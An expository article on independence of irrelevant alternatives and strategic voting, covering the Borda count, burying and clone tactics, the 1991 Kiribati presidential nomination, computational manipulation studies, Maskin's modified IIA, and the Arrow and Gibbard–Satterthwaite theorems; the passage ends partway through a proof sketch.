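# Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the manipulability of voting rules

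## Voting rules, irrelevant alternatives and strategic voting: the terms

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is, loosely, the condition that a procedure's choice between two options should not depend on a third. A committee that prefers Lisbon to Oslo for its next meeting should not switch to Oslo because somebody has added Rome to the list, or because some members have changed their minds about Rome. Economists and political theorists know the condition mainly from the study of elections, where many familiar rules violate it. A voter votes strategically when she marks a ballot that does not match her preferences because it gets her a better result than a truthful ballot would. Writers on elections often claim that a rule that violates IIA is easier to manipulate by strategic voting.

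The claim is harder to judge than it looks because the name IIA is used for three different conditions. One applies when Rome is added to the list, and another applies when someone changes their mind about Rome. The third concerns individuals rather than groups.

### Profiles, rules and majorities

A *profile* lists every voter's preferences, either as a ranking of the options or, where the ballot calls for grades, as a set of grades. A *voting rule* is a procedure that takes a profile and returns a winner. Under plurality rule, which British voters use to elect members of Parliament, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) illustrates the rule with a simplified picture of the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States.

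| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 35% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 25% | Kasich | Rubio | Trump |

Donald Trump wins under plurality with 40 per cent, although the other 60 per cent rank him last and he would lose to either rival alone. John Kasich would beat Trump by 60 to 40 and would beat Marco Rubio by 65 to 35. That makes Kasich the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on elections in the 1780s, thought such a candidate should win.

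Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. In another example from Dasgupta and Maskin, 35 per cent of voters rank three options in the order x, y, z; 33 per cent rank them y, z, x; and 32 per cent rank them z, x, y. Then 67 per cent prefer x to y, 68 per cent prefer y to z, and 65 per cent prefer z to x. For each option, there is another that about two thirds of the voters prefer. The majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each voter ranks the options in a consistent order.

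A *social welfare function* takes a profile and returns a collective ranking of all the options, possibly with ties, rather than just a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied such rankings with more than elections in mind. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he counted voting and the market as the two basic methods by which a capitalist democracy makes social choices. In *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, Grossi (2021) explains how to get a winner from a ranking and a ranking from a voting rule. The option at the top of a collective ranking is a winner, and a voting rule produces a ranking if one places its winner first, removes that option, and repeats the process to fill each following place.

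### Three conditions under one name

Arrow's IIA is a condition on social welfare functions. Take two profiles, P and P′, over the same options. If every voter ranks x against y in P′ exactly as in P, then the collective ranking must order x and y the same way in both. With f for the social welfare function, and a bar for "considering only these options":

if P|{x, y} = P′|{x, y}, then f(P)|{x, y} = f(P′)|{x, y}.

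The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has a small example. Three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. In a second profile the same voters rank them BAC, CAB and BCA. Every voter has moved B, but nobody has changed sides between A and C: the first voter still prefers A, and the other two still prefer C. So the collective order of A and C must stay as it was. Pairwise majority voting passes this test, since C beats A by two to one in both profiles and B never enters the count. (Arrow's theorem, the most famous result in the field, is that no social welfare function for three or more options can combine this condition with a handful of others that look just as mild.)

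Contraction consistency concerns the list of options. Here the profile stays fixed and the list gets shorter. Write F(P, Y) for the winner when voters with profile P choose from the list Y:

if F(P, Y) = x, and Y′ is a shorter list drawn from Y that still contains x, then F(P, Y′) = x.

One condition on voting rules is that the winner must still win if a losing candidate drops out, just as the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in her own country. John Nash used a version of this condition in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Dasgupta and Maskin adopt his version under the name IIA and note in a footnote that it is not equivalent to Arrow's. Herman Chernoff and Amartya Sen stated the same idea for decisions in general, and many economists know it by Sen's label, property α. Plurality violates the condition in the Republican example. Trump wins against Rubio and Kasich, but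 if Kasich drops out, his supporters go to Rubio, who then beats Trump by 60 to 40.

Luce's IIA, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, is about a single person whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Write p(x, Y) for the probability that she picks x from the list Y. For any two lists Y and Z that both contain x and y, and as long as none of the probabilities is zero:

p(x, Y) / p(y, Y) = p(x, Z) / p(y, Z).

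Under Luce's condition, a customer who orders coffee twice as often as tea when a café sells only those two must keep that ratio when the café adds juice. The condition is an assumption about how people behave, and it may be false, whereas Arrow's IIA and contraction consistency are standards that a procedure meets or fails. Luce's condition enters group decisions indirectly, when statisticians fit a model that assumes it to choices pooled from many people. AI developers do this when they train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers.

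Confusion between Arrow's condition and contraction consistency goes back to Arrow's own exposition. To motivate his condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the polling. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what the voters thought of the dead candidate. But the voters' preferences do not change in this example. Only the list of candidates gets shorter, which is the situation that contraction consistency covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example does not illustrate Arrow's condition. Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, agree that Arrow's formal definition concerns unavailable options, while his example illustrates a problem with losing options. They use the separate names "independence of infeasible alternatives" and "independence of losing alternatives". Whether Arrow himself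 confused the two is still in dispute. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that he had, and Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not.

A rule can meet either condition and fail the other, as the Republican example shows. Suppose Kasich withdraws after the vote and officials recount the ballots with his name struck out. The new result depends only on how voters rank Trump against Rubio, so independence of infeasible alternatives holds. But contraction consistency fails, because the winner changes from Trump to Rubio.

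Now suppose that the officials keep the original count (Trump 40, Rubio 35, Kasich 25) and only delete Kasich's line. Trump stays ahead and contraction consistency holds. This time Arrow's condition fails, because the order of Trump and Rubio in that count depended on where voters had put Kasich. If Kasich's supporters had listed Rubio first and Kasich second, Rubio would have led Trump by 60 to 40, even though no voter would have changed their preference between Rubio and Trump.

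The word "irrelevant" is also misleading, because in the technical sense it means only "other than the two options being compared". In the American presidential election of 2000, Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore, so he was a relevant option in the ordinary sense. Arrow's condition still forbids a procedure to use voters' opinions of Nader when it ranks Gore against Bush. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie considers this an equivocation, because ignoring Nader is different from ignoring Abraham Lincoln, who was not standing.

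### False ballots and altered lists

Somebody who wants to bend the result of an election can work on the ballots or on the list of options.

Voters can manipulate an election by misreporting their preferences on their ballots. Two ways to do this are *compromising* and *burying*. Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate insincerely high to stop a worse one. In the Republican example, Kasich's supporters can stop Trump from winning by voting for Rubio, their second choice. Burying means ranking a strong rival insincerely low to help a preferred candidate. It has no effect under plurality, where only first places count. It can work under the Borda count, which gives points for every place on the ballot, because a voter can lower a rival's score by moving him to the bottom.

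Parties, organisers and would-be candidates can change the result of an election by changing the list of candidates, even when every voter votes honestly. A *spoiler* is a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others wins. Kasich is a spoiler under plurality, even though he is the Condorcet winner. Trump wins with him in the race, and Rubio wins without him. *Clones* are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Under plurality a clone usually harms its original by taking some of its votes, but under the Borda count a clone can help its original. Suppose that 60 voters prefer x to y and 40 prefer y to x, so that x wins a two-way race. The party behind y then nominates a second candidate, y′, whom every voter ranks just below y. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, x gets 120 points and y gets 140, so y wins even though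 every ballot is honest.

Contraction consistency requires that the winner from a list of alternatives still win when a losing alternative is removed. A rule that satisfies this condition and always names a single winner has no spoilers, meaning that a new alternative either wins or leaves the result unchanged. To see why, suppose that x would win without z, but that y wins once z enters. Removing the loser z must then leave y as the winner, which contradicts the assumption that x wins without z.

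Arrow's IIA is relevant to misreporting because a false ballot changes the profile but not the list of candidates. When Kasich's supporters vote for Rubio, they still rank Rubio above Trump, whom they rank last throughout. Under Arrow's condition, this change could not reverse the collective order of Rubio and Trump, but under plurality it does. Burying often has the same form, because a voter who moves a strong rival below a hopeless candidate still ranks her favourite above the rival. This gives some reason to expect independence and honest voting to go together, but it falls well short of a proof, because a voter can also lie about the pair at stake, and picking one winner from many options takes more than comparing two.

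Luce's IIA does not bear directly on either sort of gaming. Like contraction consistency, it compares different lists, but it holds constant the odds of one person choosing one option over another rather than the winner of a vote.

### Strategy-proofness

A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Grossi defines this formally for rules that always return a single winner. Such a rule F is manipulable if there is even one pair of profiles, P and P\*, that are identical except for one voter's ballot, and that voter's true ranking, given in P, places F(P\*) above F(P). F is strategy-proof if no such pair exists.

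His example has three voters, who rank three options abc, bac and cba. The rule is plurality, and ties are broken alphabetically. If all three vote honestly, each option gets one vote and a wins the tie, which is the worst result for the third voter. If she votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one, and she gets her second choice.

The definition assumes that the manipulator knows everyone else's ballot. Grossi grants that this is generally unrealistic, though less so in a small committee or an election with good opinion polls. He defends it as a worst-case assumption, because nobody can tell in advance how much a manipulator will find out.

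In a large electorate one ballot rarely decides the result, so theorists also study groups. *Coalitional manipulation* occurs when a group of voters misreport their preferences and all of them prefer the new winner to the old one. Grossi recounts a case from the Roman senate, where Pliny demanded a plurality vote on three options. 102 senators ranked them abc, 101 ranked them bac, and 100 ranked them cba. Had everyone voted honestly, a would have won, which was the last choice of the 100. One of them switching from c to b could only have produced a tie between a and b, but the whole group voted for b and b won.

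If no coalition of any size can manipulate a voting rule, no single voter can either, since a coalition can have one member. Dasgupta and Maskin's definition of strategy-proofness requires this resistance to coalitions of every size. Because a large group has trouble coordinating insincere votes, they also examine a weaker version, which forbids only manipulations that arbitrarily small coalitions can carry out.

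They give two reasons to care about strategic voting. First, if citizens vote strategically, the rule works from distorted inputs and does not produce the outcomes its designers intended. Second, strategic voting burdens conscientious citizens, who already find it hard enough to study the candidates and settle their own preferences without having to learn everybody else's preferences and tactics. Grossi adds that a voter who expects others to manipulate will adapt her ballot to theirs, and they may then reconsider their own, so the burden grows and takes time away from the substance of the decision.

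A manipulable rule therefore gives some voters more influence than others, even if it counts every ballot the same way. Trump wins if Kasich's supporters vote sincerely, but they can elect Rubio if they know how the race stands and can coordinate. Voters who lack this information, or who are unwilling to misstate their preferences, have less influence than voters with the same preferences who vote strategically.

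A voting rule is either strategy-proof or not. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule must always name one winner and three or more options can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof for every possible profile. Comparing how easily imperfect rules can be manipulated therefore requires a measure of degree. The usual one is the *manipulation rate*, the share of profiles in a dataset or model in which some coalition can manipulate.

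In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Iain McLean wrote that without Arrow's independence condition, you have "gross manipulability". One can test this claim by checking whether rules that let a third option settle the contest between two others give voters more opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences than rules that don't.

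## The Borda count: moving a third candidate to change the winner

The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, a French naval officer and scientist who published it in 1784 as a remedy for the faults of plurality rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates. If there are m of them, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for a last place. The candidate with the most points wins. The totals also put the other candidates in order, so the Borda count works both as a voting rule and as a social welfare function. (Some versions count from m down to 1, which gives every candidate one extra point per ballot and changes nothing.)

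Suppose that five voters choose among three candidates.

| Number of voters | First place (2 points) | Second place (1 point) | Third place (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |

Candidate a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2 × 1 = 2. So b wins, even though three of the five voters rank a first and a would beat either rival head to head.

A candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it, so its total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all the ballots. Candidate a ranks above b on three ballots and below b on two. But b ranks above c on all five ballots, while a ranks above c on only three. Candidate b therefore beats a by seven points to six because it does better against c.

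If c withdraws, a first place is worth one point and a wins by 3 to 2, so the Borda count violates contraction consistency.

### Burying

Now let c stay in the race, and let some of the three voters who prefer a move c above b on their ballots.

| Ballots | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| One a-voter puts c above b | 6 | 6 | 3 | tie of a and b |
| Two a-voters put c above b | 6 | 5 | 4 | a |
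| All three put c above b | 6 | 4 | 5 | a |

Two voters are enough to make candidate a win. Every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before, three with a higher and two with b higher, but their collective order has reversed, which violates Arrow's IIA.

The same step is a successful manipulation. If the honest ballots give the voters' true preferences, the two voters who moved c prefer a to b, and they get a elected by misreporting their opinion of b and c. They act as a coalition of two, but one of them could do it alone if officials broke ties alphabetically.

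Showing that the Borda count violates Arrow's IIA requires only the two profiles. Calling the change a manipulation also requires knowing which profile is sincere and that the voters who changed their ballots prefer the new result. If those two voters really preferred c to b, a's victory would be honest, but the Borda count would still violate Arrow's condition. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and related results explain why voting rules so often have both problems.

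Burying becomes more powerful as the number of candidates, m, grows. A voter who ranks a directly above b adds one point to a's lead over b. If she ranks a first and b last, she adds m − 1 points. With ten candidates that is nine points, enough to cancel out nine honest voters who rank b directly above a.

Burying b is also risky, because every ballot that does so lifts c. Suppose all three a-voters bury b, and the other two voters, who prefer c to a, respond by ranking c first and b second. Then c beats a by 7 points to 6, and the a-voters get the candidate they like least.

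Borda reportedly knew about the weakness and answered, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010) takes the line from page 182 of Duncan Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). Black's book appeared more than 150 years after Borda's death, so the remark is better treated as a secondhand report.

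### Clones

In the five-voter example, every voter ranks c directly below b. This makes c a clone of b, and b's party can turn a loss into a win by nominating c, as y's party did with y′ in the earlier example.

Candidate a's party can respond by nominating its own clone, a′, whom every voter ranks directly below a. Then b's party can add d and e, and so on.

| Ballots of three voters | Ballots of two voters | Points for a | Points for b | Winner |
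|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | b, a | 3 | 2 | a |
| a, b, c | b, c, a | 6 | 7 | b |
| a, a′, b, c | b, c, a, a′ | 11 | 9 | a |
| a, a′, b, c, d | b, c, d, a, a′ | 14 | 14 | tie of a and b |
| a, a′, b, c, d, e | b, c, d, e, a, a′ | 17 | 19 | b |

Each extra clone of b adds one point to b's lead over a on two ballots, and each extra clone of a adds one point to a's lead over b on the other three. So b wins whenever its party fields more than one and a half times as many candidates as a's party. In general, a minority can beat any majority short of unanimity if it can field enough candidates.

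In *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004), the economist John Quiggin granted that Arrow's theorem leaves every nontrivial voting system open to some insincere voting, so a fatal defect has to be something much worse. He argued that strategic manipulation would make the Borda count completely unworkable if nothing restricts who may stand. A law that allowed each party only one nominee would stop the race in the table, but it would not stop burying.

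### Nauru and Kiribati

*Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly 2002) describes two small island states in the central Pacific that used the Borda count in national politics. Theorists had long assumed that no country had ever done so.

Nauru has elected its parliament by a modified Borda count since 1971. A first place is worth 1, a second place one half, a third place one third, and so on, and voters must rank every candidate. These weights favour candidates with many first places. On the five honest ballots above, a would score about 3.67 and b 3.5, so a would win without any burying. The weights also weaken the tactic. In a field of three, moving a rival from second to third lowers its score by a quarter of the difference between a first and a last place, compared with half under Borda's equal steps.

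Kiribati used equally spaced points in a setting much closer to a committee. Its constitution allows only members of parliament to stand for president and limits the field to three or four candidates. When more come forward, each member of parliament ranks four of them, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The four with the most points go on to a national plurality election.

In 1991 Kiribati's first president, Ieremia Tabai, had reached his three-term limit. Four groups in parliament nominated two candidates each. According to the Wikipedia article *1991 Kiribati presidential election*, each pair consisted of the group's preferred choice and an extra. The government and a group of independents called Waaki ae Boou then agreed to exchange preferences. The results from the 41 ballots were as follows.

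| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
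| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The first four went through. Tito, the leader of the opposition, and Tentoa, the leader of the Reitan Kiribati group, were eliminated, although Reilly counts them among the country's more popular politicians. Boanareke and Tinga went through without a single first preference. They returned to their home islands, did not campaign, and together received less than 10 per cent of the national vote in the election that made Teannaki president.

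The alliance combined both tactics described above. Its members could give their second and third preferences to its harmless extra nominees instead of to Tito. The margin was small. If three members had given their third place to Tito rather than to Tinga, Tito would have finished with 59 points and Tinga with 57. Only the four serious contenders received any first preferences. A count of first preferences alone would have nominated all four if members had filled in their ballots the same way, but they might have voted differently under a different rule.

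Reilly calls this a clear case of strategic manipulation, but he takes the facts from a 1993 study by Howard Van Trease, and the figures are totals for each candidate rather than individual ballots. Nobody recorded the members' real preferences, and a government member who honestly preferred every ally to Tito would also have left Tito off the list. The order within the alliance is hard to explain as sincere opinion. Its two serious candidates collected 24 fourth places between them, while the two men whom nobody took seriously collected 51 second and third places. An agreement would easily explain this, and Van Trease reported that observers recognised the agreement as soon as the counting began. The case fits the definition of coalitional manipulation only loosely, because the count picked four nominees rather than one winner.

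Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru, but also "precious little evidence for its absence". He warned that any findings from the two countries were impressionistic. He guessed that voters in a mass election would rarely have the information or organisation to do what 41 members of parliament did. Ludwin (1978), in *Strategic voting and the borda method*, also thought strategic voting was more likely in small committees, because the right strategy becomes less clear as the number of voters and candidates grows. But he expected it in large electorates too, since campaign managers could work out the best strategy from opinion polls and pass it on to their supporters.

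### Computing a manipulation

Burying is simple with three candidates but harder with many. The members of a coalition all put their favourite first, then must spread the remaining points on their ballots so that no rival gets enough to win.

In an example from the study by Davies and colleagues, four extra voters elect a candidate whom all four honest voters rank last. There are five candidates, and the honest voters put candidate 5 last and rotate their other preferences so that each rival has 10 points. Three extra voters who rank candidate 5 first would bring it to 12 points, so the four rivals could gain at most 2 points each, or 8 in all, without overtaking it. But those three ballots give the rivals 18 points, so at least one of them would beat candidate 5. Four extra voters bring candidate 5 to 16 points and give the rivals 24. If these voters rotate their lower preferences, each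 rival gets exactly 6 and all five candidates tie at 16. Candidate 5 then wins if ties are broken in the manipulators' favor.

Computer scientists once hoped that the difficulty of computing such a manipulation would protect elections. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that Borda manipulation is NP-hard even for a coalition of two. Roughly, this means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows. But the proof concerns the worst cases, and ordinary elections may be much easier to manipulate.

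The 2010 experiments tested that. The researchers generated random elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 honest voters. In half of the experiment, every ranking was equally likely on every ballot. In the other half, voters tended to resemble one another, with the second ballot having a 50 per cent chance of matching the first. After removing duplicates, they had more than 64,000 elections. For each one, they looked for the smallest coalition that could elect a chosen candidate. They compared the results of three quick methods with the true minimum, which they could establish in all but 178 cases.

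The oldest method, by Zuckerman and colleagues, fills in one ballot at a time, putting the favourite first and then the rivals from weakest to strongest. It never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. The two new methods treat all the coalition's ballots as a single pool of points. One gives the largest remaining score to whichever rival is furthest behind. The other gives it to the rival who can absorb the highest average across the scores they have yet to receive. Pooling is legitimate because, as the researchers proved, the points can always be sorted back into proper rankings.

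| Method | Found the minimum, unrelated voters (32,502 elections) | Found the minimum, similar voters (31,529 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| One ballot at a time | 75% | 76% |
| Largest score to the weakest rival | 83% | 42% |
| Largest score to the highest average | 99% | 99.7% |

The best method's success rate hardly fell as the elections grew. With 128 candidates and unrelated voters, it still found the minimum 98 per cent of the time, while the oldest method's rate fell from 94 per cent with 4 candidates to 66 per cent with 128.

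The difficulty of the calculation therefore gives the Borda count little protection. However, the experiments used computer-generated ballots and assumed that the coalition knows every other ballot. They also don't show that the Borda count is easier to manipulate than other rules. Under plurality, the coalition has nothing to compute because it simply votes for its candidate. The coalition size needed to elect a chosen candidate also differs from the manipulation rate, which concerns voters already in the election.

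### Maskin's defence

The Borda count has serious defenders. Reilly cites simulations by Samuel Merrill in which it was more likely than six other systems to elect the Condorcet winner. Reilly also cites the mathematician Donald Saari's claim that it minimises the chance that a small group can manipulate the result, which measured manipulation rates can help assess. Eric Maskin instead defends the rule by challenging Arrow's independence condition itself.

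Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's IIA is too strong because it discards information about how intensely people hold their preferences. In his example, 45 per cent of voters rank three options x, z, y and 55 per cent rank them y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points and a hundred voters, x wins with 245 points against 210 for y. If the first group ranks them x, y, z instead, y wins with 255 against 245. No voter has changed their ranking of x relative to y, so this violates Arrow's IIA. Maskin thinks the change of winner is a reasonable response to evidence, because a voter who ranks z between x and y probably sees a wide gap between them.

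A voter who prefers x to y does so more strongly, on average, when she ranks z between them. Suppose that she values the three options at 10, 6 and 0, and that an outsider knows she prefers x to y but not which option has which value. If she ranks z between them, x is worth 10 and y is worth 0, a gap of 10. If she ranks z last, x is worth 10 and y is worth 6, a gap of 4. If she ranks z first, x is worth 6 and y is worth 0, a gap of 6. The same holds for any three values. The outsider needs to assume only that the options are interchangeable before the ballots arrive. Maskin justifies this assumption by noting that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows which options will come up.

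He therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. Take two profiles P and P′, and suppose that every voter

- ranks x and y in the same order in P as in P′, and
- ranks the same number of other options between x and y in P as in P′.

Then f(P)|{x, y} = f(P′)|{x, y}. The first requirement alone would give Arrow's IIA. By adding the second, Maskin lets the collective order of x and y change when voters move other options into or out of the positions between them.

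The Borda count satisfies modified IIA because each ballot gives the higher-ranked of two candidates a lead of one point, plus one for each candidate ranked between them. In the five-voter example, three voters rank a directly above b, which gives a three points over b. The other two rank b above a with c in between, which gives b four points over a. On Maskin's reading, b deserves to win because the minority cares more.

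His main result is that, among continuous social welfare functions, the Borda count is the only one that satisfies modified IIA together with five other axioms:

- it works for every possible profile;
- it treats all voters alike;
- it treats all options alike;
- it responds positively when an option rises on somebody's ballot;
- if several separate groups of voters arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top of it also comes top when the groups vote together.

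Nearly every rule in use satisfies these five, so modified IIA distinguishes the Borda count from them. Plurality and runoff voting both violate modified IIA.

A special case shows why axioms that do not involve points still lead to equal steps between places. Suppose one third of the voters rank the options x, y, z, another third z, x, y, and the last third y, z, x. The profile is symmetrical, so the three options must tie. The first two groups both rank x directly above y, so by modified IIA, x and y stay tied if voters move from one of these groups to the other. Two thirds of the voters with x one place above y balance one third with y two places above x, so a gap of two places must count exactly twice as much as a gap of one.

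The theorem assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates by adding an axiom that the rule should not react too strongly to a small change in preferences. The theorem also needs its other axioms. Maskin credits Gabriel Gendler with a rule for three options, other than Borda, that satisfies all of them except the one about separate groups. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines such rules.

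Modified IIA does not prevent burying in the case that matters here. A voter who changes her ballot from a, b, c to a, c, b puts c between a and b. The second requirement then fails, so the condition does not restrict how the result between a and b may change. Maskin's own example, read in reverse, shows the tactic. If the true preferences of the 45 per cent are x, y, z, then y should win, but they can elect x by moving z into the middle. The Borda count treats their ballots as evidence of a strong preference for x over y, whether or not that preference is real.

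The condition does block some false ballots. A voter gains nothing in the contest between x and y by moving z from the top of her ballot to the bottom, or by swapping an option ranked between x and y for another. But the condition allows the number of options between x and y to count as a sign of how strongly she prefers one to the other, so it must also allow exaggeration, because a voter who exaggerates can submit the same ballot as one who sincerely holds the stronger preference.

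Maskin acknowledges in a footnote that voters sometimes have reason to misreport their rankings. He replies that asking for numerical grades would be worse, since voters would then have a reason to exaggerate even with only two options. This argument supports rankings over grades, but it doesn't support the Borda count over other rules that use rankings.

He also claims that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers, but this depends heavily on how he defines a spoiler. For Maskin, a spoiler is a candidate who changes the order of two others when some voters move that candidate from the bottom of their ballots to the top, as when Rubio takes first places from Kasich. Candidate c in the five-voter example never takes a first place from another candidate. It enters between b and a on two ballots, and modified IIA permits the resulting change of winner. So c is not a spoiler by Maskin's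 definition, even though a would have won if c had not stood.

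## The theorems that link independence to strategic voting

In the five-voter Borda election, a single change of ballots violated Arrow's IIA and also gave the voters who made it a winner they preferred. Two theorems explain why IIA violations and successful strategic voting so often occur together. Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1950, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently arrived at the second in the early 1970s.

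### The two theorems

Arrow's theorem concerns social welfare functions for three or more options and a finite number of voters. No such function meets all five of these conditions:

- it accepts every possible profile;
- it always returns a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties;
- if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking also puts x above y;
- the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y (Arrow's IIA);
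- there is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the collective one.

Dropping any one condition can make the rest achievable. The Borda count meets all of them except IIA. Pairwise majority voting with an odd number of voters fails only the second condition, because it can produce Condorcet cycles. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) states the theorem in terms of cycles. If a procedure decides each pair of options separately, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, then some profile makes it produce a cycle.

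The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules, which return only a winner. Suppose that a rule

- accepts every possible profile of strict rankings,
- always returns exactly one winner, without using chance,
- allows at least three options to win, each on some profile or other, and
- is strategy-proof.

Then the rule is a dictatorship. There is one voter whose favourite, among the options that can win at all, wins every time.

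The third condition matters because a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof. A rule that holds a majority vote between a and b and never elects c, however many voters put c first, is also strategy-proof. Friedgut and colleagues name two better-known ways around the theorem: letting voters make or receive payments, and restricting the preferences they may hold. Gibbard treated rules that use chance in a separate theorem.

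Arrow's theorem does not assume strategy-proofness, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not assume IIA, but the two are closely related. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a single proof that yields both. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) formalises two proofs of Arrow's theorem and derives the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary.

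### When one voter moves c

The connection is easiest to see with one voter. Suppose a rule elects a. One voter then moves c to a different place on her ballot and keeps a and b in the same order. No other ballot changes, but the rule now elects b.

A voter whose true ranking is the first ballot gets b instead of a by submitting the second, and she benefits if she ranks b above a.

If she ranks a above b, the move hurts her, but the reverse move would benefit a voter whose true ranking is the second ballot. That voter also prefers a to b, because only c's position differs between the two ballots. She gets b if she votes honestly, but a if she submits the first ballot.

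Either way, the rule is manipulable. This argument, which Friedgut and colleagues use in their proof, does not depend on how the rule counts votes. Strategy-proofness has to hold for every possible profile, so one hypothetical voter with the necessary ranking is enough to refute it, even though the argument does not show that such a voter exists in any particular election.

It does require her to prefer one of a and b to the other. Man and Takayama give an example, which they credit to Salvador Barberà, of what can happen when voters may be indifferent. Voter 1 chooses the winner from x, y and z. If she has several favourites, voter 2 chooses between them when z is one of them, and voter 3 chooses when it is not. Alphabetical order breaks any remaining ties. Suppose voter 2 ranks the options x, y, z and voter 3 ranks them z, y, x. If voter 1 likes all three equally, voter 2 picks x. If voter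 1 then moves z below the other two, voter 3 picks y. Voter 1 gains nothing from this change, since she likes x and y equally. The rule is strategy-proof even though the choice between x and y can depend on how voter 1 ranks z.

With strict rankings, the one-voter argument is valid, but IIA also covers changes by several voters at once. Applying the argument to each voter in turn may not work, because the winner may change from a to c before changing to b.

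Suppose that three voters hold a majority vote between a and c, and then a second majority vote between the winner and b.

| Ballots | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner of a against c | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | a, b, c | a, b, c | c, b, a | a | a |
| Voter 2 raises c | a, b, c | c, a, b | c, b, a | c | c |
| Voter 3 then lowers c | a, b, c | c, a, b | b, c, a | c | b |

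The winner changes from a to b between the first row and the last, although no voter changes the order of a and b. Neither step is a manipulation, whether taken forward or in reverse. Voter 2 raises c to the top of her ballot and gets c, and voter 3 raises b to the top of his and gets b.

Making the same two changes in the opposite order reveals a manipulation. If voter 3 lowers c first, a still wins. If voter 2 then raises c, the winner changes directly from a to b, even though she ranks a above b on both of her ballots. So if the last row gives the true preferences, voter 2 can make a win instead of b, her last choice, by moving c to the bottom of her ballot.

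Reversing the order was enough in this example, but a general proof needs a path that works for every rule. The following argument uses one such path, which is to move c down on all the ballots.

### From an honest rule to a dictator

Besides the impossibility theorem, Satterthwaite's 1975 paper showed that constructing a strategy-proof voting rule is equivalent to constructing a social welfare function with four properties, according to Eichinger's (2009) seminar slides on the paper, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*. The function must return consistent rankings and satisfy IIA. It must also satisfy citizens' sovereignty, meaning that no collective preference holds regardless of the ballots, and non-negative responsiveness, meaning that an option never falls in the collective ranking because a voter has raised it.

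One proof constructs a collective ranking from a strategy-proof rule, then uses that ranking to show that the rule has a dictator. It assumes strict rankings and at least three options, each of which can win.

Every strategy-proof voting rule is *monotonic*, which means that if x wins and some voters then change their ballots but keep x above every option it was above before, x still wins. To see why, suppose the ballots change one at a time and one voter's change makes y win instead of x. She must have ranked x above y on her old ballot, because otherwise she would have gained by changing it, so she also ranks x above y on her new ballot. But then a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

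Monotonicity in turn implies unanimity. If every voter ranks x first, x must win, because x wins at some profile and the voters can move from that profile to the unanimous one without dropping x below any alternative they had ranked it above.

If every voter moves two options, x and y, to the top of their ballot without changing the order of the two, then x or y must win. Suppose a third option, z, won instead. Every voter now ranks x above z, so if they all move x and z to the top in that order, x comes first on every ballot and wins by unanimity. But z has not fallen below any option, so by monotonicity z should still win, which is a contradiction.

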